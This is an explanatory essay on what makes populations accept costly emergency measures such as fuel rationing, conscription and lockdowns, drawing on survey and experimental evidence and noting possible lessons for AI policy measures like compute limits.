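# What makes populations accept costly emergency measures, and what this implies for AI policy

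## What acceptance means and how it is measured

Costly emergency measures are rules by which a government asks much of the population to give something up while the country deals with a danger. Governments have rationed food and petrol in wartime, closed workplaces during epidemics and limited heating when fuel ran short. Some of these measures kept wide support for years, while people evaded others or openly revolted against them. Political scientists, psychologists and economists have tried to explain the difference, mainly with surveys, experiments and comparisons between countries.

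The same question now arises in artificial intelligence (AI) policy. Governments may want to limit compute, the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. They may have to ask taxpayers to support workers whom AI displaces. They may also seek emergency powers over AI models, meaning legal authority to act faster or go further than ordinary law allows during a crisis. Little is known about how a whole population would respond to such measures, and most of the relevant evidence comes from older emergencies unrelated to AI.

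### Acceptance, compliance and legitimacy

Sri Lanka began rationing fuel on 15 March 2026, as conflict in the Middle East disrupted oil supplies. According to Bernama's *Sri Lanka Introduces Weekly Fuel Quota Amid Supply Uncertainty* (2026), a car could buy 15 litres a week, a motorbike 5 and a bus 60. Drivers had to register on a government website and show a QR code at the pump. Officials wanted to stop hoarding and panic buying, and to share the limited stock fairly.

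A motorist in Colombo accepts the fuel ration if she approves of it or at least tolerates it. Researchers usually measure acceptance by survey. She complies if she keeps to her 15 litres, whatever she thinks of the rule. Legitimacy is her belief that the government has the right to give the order and that people ought to obey it.

A person can easily show one of these without the others. She may think rationing is right for the country and still buy a neighbour's unused quota, which is acceptance without compliance. Myanmar's military regime also rationed petrol in 2026, and DVB (2026), a Burmese news outlet, reported that drivers had to show vehicle tax papers at the station. Petrol cost about 2,800 kyat a litre at the station and as much as 10,000 on the black market. That gave a driver who thought the regime had no right to govern the same reason to queue with his papers as one who supported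 it, so his compliance is not evidence of legitimacy. He might even have welcomed rationing if it shortened the queue, while still rejecting the regime.

People can also dislike a measure and still consider it legitimate. *Why die for the state?*, an essay about the winner of the Johan Skytte Prize, a Swedish award in political science, describes young Swedes who left reluctantly for military training. They disliked living with strangers and putting their lives on hold, but few disputed the state's right to call them up.

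### Levi's theory of contingent consent

The winner was Margaret Levi, an American political scientist whose work starts from a puzzle about self-interest. Suppose the motorist in Colombo cares only about herself. The ration keeps buses and ambulances running, and she benefits from that whether or not she sticks to it, because her own few litres make no difference. Sticking to it means driving less, so she will cheat whenever the extra petrol is worth more to her than the penalty multiplied by her chance of being caught. If every motorist reasons like this, the government needs an inspector at almost every pump. Conscription makes the puzzle harder, since no share in a victory could make up for a soldier's own death. Yet Levi (1997), in *Consent, Dissent and Patriotism*, observes that citizens of democracies comply with demands for money and men far more than coercion can explain.

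Part of Levi's answer is what she calls quasi-voluntary compliance. In *A Weapon Against War* (1992), Levi and DeTray use the term for cases where people obey a rule because they think it right, but still weigh the burdens and face penalties if they disobey. Levi, Sacks and Tyler argue in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (2009) that fear of detection may move some people, but the belief that the authorities will catch other offenders matters more, because it assures willing people that they are not alone in complying. The Morning, a Colombo newspaper, reported that Sri Lanka threatened to suspend the licences of filling stations that ignored the QR system. That threat could give the same assurance even to drivers who never meant to cheat.

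The rest of the answer is contingent consent. Levi argues that most citizens consent if they believe the government is treating them fairly and other citizens are doing their share. The second condition is similar to one in experimental economics, where conditional cooperators contribute to a common good if they expect enough others to. When the United States rationed petrol in the Second World War, officials gave some VIPs, including several members of Congress, an "X" sticker that allowed unlimited purchases. The National Park Service's *Rationing of Non-Food Items on the World War II Home Front* calls this controversial. Ordinary drivers lost hardly any petrol to those stickers, so self-interest alone would have given them little reason to mind.

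Levi's own test case is military service, for which Levi and DeTray used applications for conscientious objector status as a rough gauge of consent. They distinguished three groups: absolutists, who refuse to fight under any circumstances; opportunists, who only want to avoid the army; and people whose refusal depends on how they judge the war, the fairness of the draft and the consequences of refusing. The third group engages in "contingent dissent", the reverse of contingent consent.

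Americans largely consented to the draft in the Second World War. About 34.5 million men registered, and some 72,000 (0.2 per cent) asked for exemption as conscientious objectors. Many Americans withdrew their consent during the Vietnam War. Draft boards granted 5.6 objector exemptions for every 100 men the army inducted in 1968, and 14.2 by 1970.

The comparison is hard to interpret because objecting had also become easier. In 1965 the Supreme Court dropped the requirement that an objector believe in a supreme being, and draft boards grew more lenient as the war went on. A low count of objectors, in turn, can mean only that objecting is dangerous. In the First World War the army inducted 20,873 recognised objectors, and about 80 per cent gave up their stand after a spell in training camps, where many suffered abuse. Levi and DeTray acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the Vietnam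 rise came from disapproval and how much from objecting being easier. Their best evidence that disapproval mattered comes from the Korean War. By their reckoning, objecting was about as hard then as in the Second World War, yet a larger share of men applied.

In Canada in 1917, both of Levi's conditions failed at once. The government imposed conscription despite opposition from French speakers, many of whom were furious. Levi's chapter *Giving and Refusing Consent* (1997) describes how English speakers then saw French Canadians evading the draft and deserting, and grew angry that others were not doing their share.

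### Tyler's account of fair procedure

The psychologist Tom Tyler focuses mostly on how officials behave, rather than on what neighbours do, as Levi does. On his account, people feel bound by a decision because of who made it and how, so a fair procedure leads them to obey by creating legitimacy. A procedure is fair if people have a say, and if officials apply known rules neutrally and openly and treat those affected with respect. A motorist who is refused extra petrol may still feel bound by the decision if someone heard her case and explained the answer.

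Levi and colleagues joined the two accounts in one model, in which a felt obligation to obey (value-based legitimacy) leads to actual compliance (behavioural legitimacy). The obligation depends on procedural justice, which they take from Tyler, and on the trustworthiness of government. Trustworthiness covers leaders' motives, government performance and administrative competence, including whether the government enforces the law and keeps its officials honest. Fellow citizens enter the model only through enforcement, so it largely leaves out the half of contingent consent that concerns them.

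Levi and colleagues tested the model on interviews from 2005 with more than 23,000 people in 18 African countries, who were asked whether the tax department, the courts and the police "always have the right" to make people obey. Moving from the worst to the best view of administrative competence raised the probability of agreeing by 17.33 percentage points on average, compared with 8.37 for procedural justice and 1.98 for performance. This ranking may partly reflect how each factor was measured, since competence combined several questions about enforcement and corruption, procedural justice rested on two, and performance on a single question about whether the household had gone without food. In American studies that the same article reviews, procedural justice and trust rank first. The African data also cover only stated beliefs, not whether anyone paid their taxes.

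### Measuring what people think

Opinion polls are the usual measure of acceptance, but the results depend heavily on the question. Support for an aim is a poor guide to support for the sacrifice it requires. According to figures that Levi and DeTray reproduce, 61.5 per cent of Australians wanted to go on fighting in Vietnam in September 1966, but two months later only 37.9 per cent wanted to send national servicemen there.

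Polls about hypothetical measures are even less reliable. *Americans' support for future pandemic policies* reports that 71 per cent of adults said they would probably support a mask requirement in shops for two or three months in a future pandemic like Covid-19, but warns that opinion could change with the details of a real outbreak.

A single question about support also misses what people dislike about a measure. Foad, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *The limitations of polling data in understanding public support*, asked 212 people in Britain about lockdown in June 2020 and reached 150 of them again in December. On a scale from −5 to +5, support for the more popular restrictions averaged almost +4 in June. Yet the same people judged that the harm outweighed the benefits, both for individuals (an average of −1.23) and for society (−1.01). They also tended to agree that Covid-19 must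 be serious because the government did not impose lockdowns for other illnesses. If that holds beyond a small online sample, a poll taken after a measure begins partly reflects the effect of the measure itself, so it is not fully independent evidence of support for the government's decision.

*Public participation in crisis policymaking* similarly argues that general questions about lockdown do not reveal how people value one policy against another. To measure this, it used an exercise in which about 30,000 Dutch citizens advised their government on which restrictions to relax.

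Conjoint experiments address the same problem. A researcher shows each respondent two versions of a petrol ration that differ at random in, say, the weekly amount, the exemptions for officials, the fines and the end date, and asks which they prefer. Suppose respondents choose versions without exemptions 58 per cent of the time and versions with them 42 per cent. Because the other features vary at random, the 16-point gap estimates the effect of the exemptions. But this measures only a preference between two rations, and a respondent may detest both. The average can also hide a minority who feel strongly enough to block roads. The choice is also hypothetical, since respondents do not have to live with the ration they pick.

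### Measuring what people do

The cheapest way to measure compliance is to ask people whether they comply, but their answers can be very inaccurate. *Self-reported vs Directly Observed Face Mask Use in Kenya* (Jakubowski, Egger and colleagues, 2021) compared telephone interviews with what observers saw in 71 villages and 10 markets in one Kenyan subcounty. In about 88 per cent of reports, people said they always or sometimes wore a mask in public. Of the 9,533 people observed, about 10 per cent wore or carried a mask, and under 5 per cent wore one correctly. The two groups were not the same people, and many of those observed were alone, when a mask was least useful. But the gap was also large on public transport, where people said they always wore a mask in 82 per cent of reports and observers saw 15 per cent wearing one properly.

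Researchers disagree about how far this applies to other countries. *The role of race and scientific trust* cites Danish work that found no sign of such bias and experiments elsewhere that did. *How to Survey Citizens' Compliance with COVID-19 Public Health Measures* (Daoust, Nadeau and colleagues, 2020) tested "face-saving" questions, which make it less embarrassing to admit a lapse. Canadians reported less compliance when asked this way, and *A guilt-free strategy increases self-reported non-compliance with COVID-19 preventive measures* found the same pattern in a study of 12 countries.

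A list experiment goes further and hides each person's answer altogether. Grépin, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the truth*, read half of their respondents a list of four harmless activities, such as listening to the radio or sending mobile money, and asked only how many they had done in the past week. The other half heard the same list with one more item, going without a mask in public. Chance decided who heard which list, so:

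share who went without a mask = average count for the long list − average count for the short list

If the averages were 2.9 and 2.4, half the group had gone without a mask, but nobody, including the interviewer, can tell which half. Researchers compared this method's results with answers to direct questions and estimated that people over-reported mask use by almost 40 percentage points in Kenya, 30 in Nigeria and 20 in Bangladesh.

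Those gaps are probably too large. Someone who forgot a mask once could truthfully count the extra item and still be classed as compliant on the direct question, which only required wearing one "most of the time". When Grépin and colleagues accepted only "all of the time", the gaps shrank considerably. The method also fails if people misunderstand the task or if the extra item changes how they count the others. In Bangladesh, between 30 and 40 per cent claimed to have done nothing on either list, which is hard to believe because the items included calling a friend or relative.

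Records of behaviour don't rely on what people say in interviews. During the pandemic, researchers used location data from mobile phones to see how far people travelled. These data cover only people who carry a phone, and they don't show whether a trip was permitted. They also don't show whether people travelled less because they were obeying the rules, because they feared infection, or because nowhere was open.

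Consumption figures have the same weakness. The Morning reported that the head of Sri Lanka's state oil company expected the QR ration to cut fuel use by 20 per cent. Nigerian petrol use fell by 31 per cent between January and August 2026, from 60.2 to 41.6 million litres a day, which Shuaibu's *Nigeria* (2026) attributes to soaring prices. In a country with a ration, a fall of that size would have looked like compliance. Sri Lanka's figures rose at first. News 1st's *Fuel Consumption Nearly Doubles In March* (2026) appeared two days after the ration began, but sales figures record purchases, not use, so drivers filling up while they could may account for much of the surge. Within a week, the car quota had risen to 25 litres, according to Bernama's *Sri Lanka Raises Weekly Fuel Quotas, Announces Further Price Hike* (2026), so an amount of fuel that exceeded the limit on Friday could have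 been well within it on Sunday.

Evasion can look like compliance in official records. *Fuel frugality policy drives growth in black market*, from CNI News, described drivers in Myanmar who cloned other people's number plates and used up those people's fuel quotas. The official system would show the original car and its clone as a single car within its limit.

### Selection and analogy

Governments tend to impose measures they expect people to accept, which biases the set of cases available for study, and better instruments would not remove that bias. In May 1942 the British War Cabinet Offices commissioned a survey on rationing household fuel before the government had announced a complete scheme. The Ministry of Information's *Fuel Rationing* (1942) found 53.5 per cent in favour and 35.3 per cent against, with almost 60 per cent of miners opposed. Australian voters twice rejected conscription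 for overseas service in the First World War. Their governments then sent no conscripts abroad until late in the Second World War, and then only to parts of the South Pacific. They sent none to Korea. Levi's theory accounts for this by treating policy as a response to both how citizens behave and how rulers expect them to behave.

Governments tend to drop measures they expect people to reject, so historians mostly study the ones that looked bearable. High compliance with those measures is weak evidence of how people would have responded to the ones that were dropped. Selection can also hide causes. If ministers exempt every group likely to resist, compliance will look high everywhere, and researchers won't be able to tell what effect the exemptions had. This makes cases like Canada in 1917, where the government went ahead despite known opposition, valuable. Conjoint experiments also help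 because researchers can include a ration that no minister would dare to propose, though participants respond only to a hypothetical measure.

Most of the cases also have little to do with new technology. Petrol rationing divides up something drivers already use and can see running short, and a lockdown responds to a disease people can catch. A limit on compute would hold back a technology whose benefits many people want, to prevent harms that may not have happened yet, and it would first affect a small number of companies. Some of the psychology may still carry over, since people can resent unfair exemptions from limits on chips as well as petrol. But this is an argument by analogy, and it has to be made separately for each finding.

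## Believing that the danger is real and the measure works

A motorist who doubts that fuel is short has little reason to accept a ration. Even if she believes it is short, she may object because she thinks rationing won't help. According to *When and Why Do People Accept Public-Policy Interventions?*, a review of psychological research, awareness of a problem makes people want the government to step in. They then accept a particular policy if they think it is effective, fair and not too intrusive, and acceptance leads to compliance.

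### Which beliefs go with support

Most of the survey evidence concerns climate policy. A 2022 meta-analysis pooled 89 earlier datasets covering 119,465 people in 33 countries. The surveys asked people whether they supported a tax or law meant to limit climate change, and about their beliefs, values and background. The table shows how strongly some of these correlated with support.

| What the surveys measured | Correlation with support (r) |
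|---|---|
| Fairness, all measures | 0.65 |
| Fairness of the distribution across groups | 0.73 |
| Fairness "for me" | 0.17 |
| Effectiveness | 0.54 |
| Concern about climate change | 0.48 |
| Trust | 0.23 |
| Knowledge about climate change | 0.14 |
| Age, income and gender | −0.07 to 0.04 |

The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to +1. An r of +1 means that two answers rise together in an exact straight line, and an r of 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. If both answers follow bell curves and r is 0.54, a person whose belief in a policy's effectiveness is above the median has about a 68 per cent chance of being above the median in support as well. With an r of 0.14, the chance is about 54 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected if the answers were unrelated.

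Support is therefore much more closely linked to worry about climate change than to knowledge. Fairness to oneself matters far less than fairness across groups, which fits Levi's view that people care about more than their own costs. Belief that a policy works was more strongly linked to support for regulations, such as bans (0.73), than to support for taxes and other economic policies (0.49). That comparison was exploratory, but it is relevant because most emergency measures are regulations.

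These correlations don't show that the beliefs cause the support. They are zero-order correlations, so each one relates two answers without adjusting for anything else. Someone who likes the party behind a fuel tax may support the tax first and then conclude that it must be fair and effective. Political outlook could also produce both the belief and the support. Some of the correlation may come from the questionnaire itself, since people like to sound consistent and "this tax is fair" is close in meaning to "I support this tax".

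In *Mainstreaming sustainable consumption through regulation*, Nykänen, Räikkönen and colleagues address part of this problem by analysing several beliefs at once. They asked 1,999 Finnish adults about four proposals to reduce meat consumption, each of which was accepted by between 25 and 35 per cent. Perceived fairness again had the strongest link with acceptance, while perceived effectiveness and intrusiveness had weaker links. People who saw greater environmental risks were more accepting, mostly because they also judged the policies more favourably. But the data come from a single survey, so they still cannot show which belief came first.

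Climate taxes also differ from emergency measures in that they address a slow danger, mostly cost people money, and in many surveys were only hypothetical. A lockdown responds to a danger that can grow within days, and it can stop people from working or seeing relatives. In addition, 64 per cent of the climate sample came from Europe, while Africa and India had one study each. The correlations are a good reason to look at fairness and effectiveness first, but the exact ranking may not hold in an emergency.

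### Telling people that a policy works

Experiments can show whether belief in effectiveness causes support. Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, pooled 36 studies in which chance decided who received evidence about a policy. One message, for example, said that a tax would reduce obesity by 1.6 per cent. The control group usually got only background information. Because the studies used different scales, the review converted each result into a standardised mean difference (SMD):

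SMD = (average support with the message − average support without it) ÷ standard deviation of support

Evidence that a policy works raised support for it by 0.11 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.15), which would take a policy from 50 per cent support to about 54 per cent. Evidence that a policy fails or has bad side effects lowered support by 0.14 standard deviations, which would take it from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent.

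These effects are small compared with a correlation of 0.54, which means that people one standard deviation apart in belief differ in support by 0.54 standard deviations on average. But a short message changes belief by less than one standard deviation, so its effect on support should be smaller too. If the whole correlation is causal and a message raises belief by 0.2 standard deviations, support should rise by 0.2 × 0.54, or about 0.11, which is the effect that Reynolds and colleagues found. The result would be the same if only a third of the correlation were causal and the message raised belief by 0.6. Researchers need to measure belief as well as support to tell these explanations apart. Only one article in the review directly tested whether messages raise support by changing belief, with three experiments on a confectionery tax. Some of its messages did not raise support, but those that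 did worked mainly by convincing people that the tax would be effective.

So believing that a measure works probably does increase support for it, though nobody knows how much of the correlation this effect explains. The review rated 26 of the 35 tests of positive messages at high risk of bias, mostly because researchers had not checked whether their measure of support was valid. The other nine tests gave almost the same result (0.12). The evidence on negative messages is weaker, since seven of the ten tests were rated at high risk of bias and the other three showed no clear effect. Most of the studies were American, and most of the policies concerned health.

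The experiments also gave people one message at a time, whereas a government announcing a ration has opponents who will say it won't work. If the opposing messages are about equally powerful, they could cancel out. Messages that admitted uncertainty about a policy's effects raised support about as much as those that did not, which is more encouraging for officials who want to be candid, although the review had too few studies to rule out a difference.

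### American doubts about the oil shortage

Petrol ran short in the United States after Arab oil producers imposed an embargo in 1973, but many Americans did not believe the shortage was real. *Public Opinion About Energy* (Farhar, Weis and colleagues, 1979) reviewed 115 surveys and found that in early 1974 about 75 per cent of Americans thought someone had contrived the energy shortage. By late 1977 that share was about 40 per cent, and 56 per cent thought the shortage was real.

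Oil companies got most of the blame. In a 1977 poll described in Resources' *Public perceptions of the energy problem*, 70 per cent agreed that the companies had "conspired" to worsen shortages and raise prices. Another poll that year found that about 60 per cent thought the president was exaggerating the problem. About a third of people also believed the United States produced all the oil it needed, although imports supplied about half.

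Drivers had some reason to be suspicious. Farhar and colleagues cite interviews in which people noticed that more fuel became available once prices rose, and took this as proof that companies had been holding it back. An economist would expect the same pattern in a real shortage, because higher prices reduce demand and bring more fuel to market. But company profits also rose in the same period, which made the conspiracy theory seem more plausible. According to the Department of Energy, President Jimmy Carter ordered an investigation in May 1979 into the oil companies' part in that year's petrol shortage.

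Disbelief seems to have returned in 1979, although the poll results conflict. CBS News' *Poll* reports that in November only 37 per cent thought energy shortages were real, while 54 per cent did not. Three months earlier, according to *Space Solar Power Review* (1982), 73 per cent had agreed that the energy crisis was "real, and is a clear and present danger to the country". Opinion may have changed, but the wording probably explains much of the gap. A person could worry about dependence on foreign oil and still think that companies had staged the queues at petrol stations. People also tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads out.

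Farhar and colleagues report a 1976 survey of 499 people in Lansing, Michigan, in which 46 per cent of those who believed in the energy crisis found petrol rationing acceptable, compared with 14 per cent of those who did not believe in it. An added federal tax on petrol was acceptable to 18 per cent of believers and 5 per cent of non-believers. National surveys found weaker and less consistent differences. Even in Lansing, more than half of the believers did not accept rationing, so belief in the danger was far from sufficient.

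Belief had even less to do with how much energy people used. Researchers in Michigan found no significant difference in household energy consumption between believers and doubters. The doubters had cut their use slightly more, but that could have been chance. Higher prices gave both groups a reason to save, which may have hidden any effect of belief. Saving was also voluntary, so the result does not show how doubters would have behaved under a compulsory ration.

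*Is the Energy Crisis Real?* (Shames, 1981) reports that in the summer of 1979 about three-quarters of Americans said they would willingly drive less, or at least tolerate it, if they were sure that the shortage was real or that driving less would reduce dependence on foreign oil. This suggests that disbelief held back a good deal of support, though the question was hypothetical and people may have overstated their willingness.

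### Carter's standby rationing plan

In March 1979 Carter sent Congress a plan for rationing petrol in a future emergency, which a 1975 law required him to prepare. As Carter (1979) explains in *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan Statement on Senate Approval of the Plan*, the government would give vehicle owners allotments for up to three registered vehicles per household, based on each state's past petrol use. Farmers and other critical users would get priority, and state governors would control a reserve of 8 per cent for local problems. Approving the plan would not start rationing, and Congress could reconsider it before a president used it. Carter said, "We do not expect that we will ever need to use this plan."

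The Senate approved the rationing plan by 58 votes to 39, according to NZPA's *Senate passes ration plan*. The House of Representatives then rejected it on 10 May by 246 votes to 159, as Voteview's *96th Congress > House > Vote 128* (1979) shows. Californians were already queuing for petrol, and five days before the House vote, Carter warned in *Gasoline Shortages in California Statement by the President* (1979) that the rest of the country would face similar problems that summer.

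Public disbelief may have made the plan easier to reject, but there is good evidence that members also objected to it as unfair. Two days before the House vote, Carter amended the plan because members of both Houses had complained that it treated states, and citizens within them, unfairly (*Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan Message to the Congress Transmitting Contingency Plan No. 6*, 1979). A representative who fully believed in the shortage could still vote against a plan that gave her own state too little. The votes alone do not show how many members opposed the plan for each reason.

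A second attempt also ran into trouble when the House voted 232 to 187 for an amendment that would have let Congress reject a rationing plan twice, first when the president drew it up and again when he tried to use it, according to The Michigan Daily's *Rationing bill collapses in House*. Carter signed a replacement law in November 1979. In July 1980, when the new plan was close to taking effect, a House committee rejected an attempt to block it by a vote of only 22 to 20. The Christian Science Monitor's *House committee keeps gasoline-rationing bill alive* (1980) explains that a president could use the plan only if petroleum supplies fell 20 per cent short for at least 30 days. That condition meant the shortage would be hard to deny by the time anyone had to accept a ration, but it also ruled out rationing early to keep a smaller shortage from growing.

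### Fear and legal orders in 2020

People who believe in a danger may change their behaviour before the government tells them to. This made it hard to measure what the first Covid-19 lockdown orders achieved, because people became frightened of the virus at about the same time as governments acted. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) separated the effect of the orders from the effect of fear, using location data from about 45 million American mobile phones to count customer visits to 2.25 million businesses between 1 March and 16 May 2020.

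Places with stay-at-home orders tended to have worse outbreaks, which could also keep people away from businesses. A simple comparison of places and weeks with and without orders, which suggested that the orders cut visits by about half, could therefore overstate their effect. Goolsbee and Syverson instead compared businesses in the same week and the same commuting zone, an area with a shared local economy, but on different sides of a legal border. For example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under an order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, just across the border in Iowa, were not. People on both sides read much the same local news and had similar reasons to worry about infection, so a difference in visits should mostly reflect the order.

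Visits fell by about 60 per cent overall, and the orders explained only about 7 percentage points of that. The estimate was almost the same whether the comparison used places that never had an order or places that imposed one later than their neighbours. Activity fell by about 8 per cent when governments imposed orders and rose by about 5 per cent when they repealed them, so lifting the orders did not bring most customers back.

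Several patterns in the data suggest that people were afraid of the virus, though the data don't measure fear directly. Visits to businesses began to fall before most lockdown orders took effect, and they fell further in counties with more Covid-19 deaths. People also avoided crowded shops. NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business* (2020) reports that visits dropped by 70 per cent at the largest fifth of businesses in each industry and by 45 per cent at the smallest fifth.

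The 7 points may understate the effect of government action. If an order in Illinois convinced people in Iowa that the virus was serious, visits would have fallen on both sides of the border, and the comparison would miss that part of the order's effect. It would also miss any effect of national warnings, or of school closures on both sides. The estimate measures only the extra effect of being under a local order, in one country, during the first weeks of an alarming epidemic.

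An order can be worthwhile even if its effect is small. In an article from Chicago Booth, Syverson points out that people take precautions only until the inconvenience outweighs the benefit to themselves. They don't fully consider the risk they pose to others, so an order can help if it makes them more careful than they would choose to be.

The finding suggests that many lockdowns required people to give up less than it appeared. A person who has already stopped going to restaurants gives up little when the government closes them. Some early support for lockdowns may have depended on this. If so, it would weaken as fear faded and people wanted to go out again, even if the rules stayed the same.

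### The difficulty with prevention

If fear depends on visible harm, a successful measure can weaken the belief in the danger that led people to support it. Suppose a government closes workplaces and few people die. That could mean the closures worked or that the disease was never very dangerous. The public sees the deaths that happened and the businesses that closed, but can't see how many people would have died without the closures.

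Some simple arithmetic shows how little a good outcome can teach people. Imagine a citizen who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger is real, and an 80 per cent chance that the measure will prevent harm if it is. She starts with three possibilities:

- the danger is real and the measure works (40 per cent);
- the danger is real and the measure fails (10 per cent);
- there was never a serious danger (50 per cent).

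If no harm follows, she can rule out only the second possibility. The other two now have chances of 40/90 and 50/90, or about 44 and 56 per cent. She therefore thinks it a little less likely that the danger was real (44 per cent, down from 50) and a little more likely that the measure was needed and worked (44 per cent, up from 40). A reasonable person should not turn sharply against the measure just because nothing happened. But she has learned little in its favour, and by then she knows exactly what she had to give up for it.

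Real people may react more strongly than this, and some evidence suggests that their concern follows what they can see. During the 1979 petrol shortage, 38 per cent of Americans named energy as the country's most important problem, ahead of inflation at 28 per cent. Shames observes that interest faded as the queues shortened. Concern also fell after the embargo. In surveys that Farhar and colleagues describe, the share calling the energy shortage the most important national problem dropped from about 30 per cent in November 1973 to under 10 per cent in May 1974. These shifts show how quickly public concern can fade while the underlying problem, here dependence on imported oil, remains. They do not prove that successful prevention leads to disbelief, since no preventive measure had clearly ended either shortage.

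Goolsbee and Syverson's results suggest that people go out less when local deaths rise. If so, a lockdown that reduces deaths should also reduce the fear that keeps people at home, and infections and fear could then rise again. However, Foad and colleagues' British respondents tended to treat the lockdown itself as a sign that Covid-19 was serious, so it may have offset some of the decline in fear as deaths fell.

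Governments can make the missing evidence easier to see by comparing similar places with and without a measure, as Goolsbee and Syverson did. They can also publish a forecast before acting, so that people can compare it with the outcome. Neither method is decisive, because a sceptic can say that the places differed in other ways or that the forecast was too gloomy. If the experiments on persuasion are a guide, even good evidence that a measure worked would raise support by only a few percentage points.

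## Equal shares in wartime rationing

Carter's petrol plan ran into trouble partly because members of Congress thought it shared out the petrol unfairly. During the Second World War, the British government had to share out much of the country's food fairly, and it usually gave each person the same amount. Food rationing began in January 1940 and lasted until 1954, long after the danger that first justified it had passed.

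### How the British system worked

Britain relied heavily on imports, and a ship full of butter or petrol could not carry supplies for the army. The government could have cut civilian demand by raising taxes, but the historian Mark Roodhouse explains in *Rationing returns* that officials rejected this for petrol because it would have been slow and unfair. Drivers bought their licences once a year, so a higher fee would have taken months to change their behaviour. A higher petrol tax would have hit owners of motorbikes and second-hand cars hardest, while firms would have passed the cost on in their prices. Many people also expected rationing because they remembered food and fuel prices soaring in the First World War until the government introduced it.

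Under the main food scheme, almost everyone received the same amount of foods such as bacon, butter and sugar, whatever they earned. Among the few exceptions, Adams and de Zwarte's *Rationing in Britain during World War II* mentions smaller rations for children, with proportionally more fat and protein, and extra milk for nursing mothers. Because the rule was simple, people knew what their neighbours were entitled to. That gave them some of the assurance Levi's theory requires, that others are doing their share.

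To keep shops from running out, each person had to register with a particular shop, which received enough for its registered customers and cancelled a coupon at each sale, according to the British Geriatrics Society's *As We Once Were*. Customers could no longer shop around, but they also no longer had to rush to buy their rations before others did. Price control served a similar purpose for people with little money, who might otherwise have been unable to afford their rations.

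Equal rations don't meet everyone's needs equally, however. Suppose that rationed foods provide 1,500 calories a day. An office worker who needs 2,500 must find another 1,000 elsewhere, while a miner who needs 4,000 must find 2,500. The government left bread and potatoes off the ration during the war, so the miner could fill up on those. If these had been rationed too, either heavy workers would have gone hungry or officials would have had to decide how much extra each occupation deserved.

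Canteens were the other source of extra food. Adams and de Zwarte write that heavy workers were entitled to larger rations, but MOI Digital's *Where Meals Are Eaten*, a wartime document from the Ministry of Information's archive, describes a policy of supporting coupon-free canteen meals "instead of giving extra coupons". According to MOI Digital's *Feeding Outside the Home*, every factory with more than 250 workers had to have a canteen. Canteens fed workers without giving some households visibly better ration books than others, but many workers did not eat there. Of 4,490 workers interviewed in February 1943, 61 per cent had a canteen that served hot dinners, but only 21 per cent had eaten dinner there the day before. Over half of those with a canteen said it could serve no more than half the workforce. Some workers preferred to go home or disliked the food.

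The government used points to ration clothes and, later, foods such as tinned goods. Each person received a fixed number of points, and each item required points as well as money. If tinned salmon ran short, officials could raise the number of points it required to reduce demand. A family that disliked salmon could spend its points on something else. Soap rationing worked in a similar way. According to a wartime booklet in The 1940s Experiment's *Rationing in the UK* (2022), people had two coupons every four weeks, which they could use for toilet soap, flakes, powder or other kinds.

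Points gave people some choice but did not guarantee that any particular item would be in stock. The economist Brian Reddaway, whose views Roodhouse describes, therefore preferred fixed rations for essential foods and for petrol. Supplies of milk and eggs varied so much by season and place that the government set up separate distribution schemes for them, to avoid promising a regular ration that it could not always supply.

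It was illegal to sell, swap or even give away coupons. Officials refused to allow any trade because they feared it would undermine the moral basis of rationing, equality of sacrifice. The ban seems wasteful, since a poor family with clothing coupons it could not afford to use would gain from selling them to a richer one. In 1941 the economist Michał Kalecki suggested that the government buy back unused coupons, so that poor people could legally get some money for them. By 1947 some officials were more open to trading. A Treasury planner proposed a tradable ration for petrol, tobacco and other goods that Britain bought with scarce dollars, and senior colleagues liked the trading because it would redistribute money to poorer people. The departments that ran rationing blocked the plan, arguing that it would confuse the public and that legal trading would encourage forgery.

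### What people told the Wartime Social Survey

The Wartime Social Survey, a government research unit, interviewed 2,530 housewives in June and July 1942 about seven food schemes. The percentages below come from its *Food Schemes (ii)*.

| Scheme | Approved | Doubtful | Disapproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationing | 90.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Points rationing | 86.0 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Price control | 79.9 | 14.1 | 6.0 |
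| National and priority milk | 77.3 | 14.6 | 8.1 |
| National wheatmeal bread | 51.6 | 13.2 | 35.2 |
| Oranges sold first to families with children under five | 47.4 | 13.8 | 38.8 |
| British Restaurants (cheap public canteens) | 40.1 | 55.7 | 4.2 |

When interviewers asked for reasons, 62.6 per cent of all the housewives said they approved of rationing because everyone got a fair share, while 24.1 per cent called it necessary or the best possible arrangement. Fairness was also the most common reason for approving of the points system, at 47.2 per cent. Most of the few who disapproved of rationing wanted more food, and only 0.2 per cent of the sample said it worked unfairly.

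Responses were less favourable when the question was more open. In June 1942, interviewers for the Wartime Social Survey's *Food Rationing (i)* asked 2,047 people, "What do you think about Food Rationing?" and wrote down their words. Of these, 53.8 per cent approved of the idea, 26.7 per cent made no criticism and 14.4 per cent were dissatisfied. Only 12.1 per cent mentioned fairness as a reason to approve. Fairness was the main reason housewives gave when asked for a reason, but it may not have been the first thing most people thought of.

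MOI Digital's *Attitudes to Rationing*, a later official summary, reports that all 4,577 people who were asked the open question approved of rationing in principle. The two surveys don't support this, because 4,577 is the sum of their samples (2,530 and 2,047) and both recorded people who disapproved or were dissatisfied. The summary's account of people's comments is more useful. It suggests that the feeling that nobody else had more "gives people great peace of mind".

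More than a third of the housewives interviewed criticised the bread and the orange scheme, which suggests that their approval of rationing was not just reluctance to criticise a wartime policy to a government interviewer.

The open survey also shows that heavy workers found equal rations hardest to bear. In heavy industry, 30 per cent were dissatisfied, compared with 7.3 per cent of professionals and managers. Those groups had only 150 and 137 members, so the exact figures are uncertain, but outdoor and other heavy workers were almost as dissatisfied (28.9 per cent). Most of them said they did not get enough to eat. Heavy workers most wanted more meat, and extra bread could not replace it.

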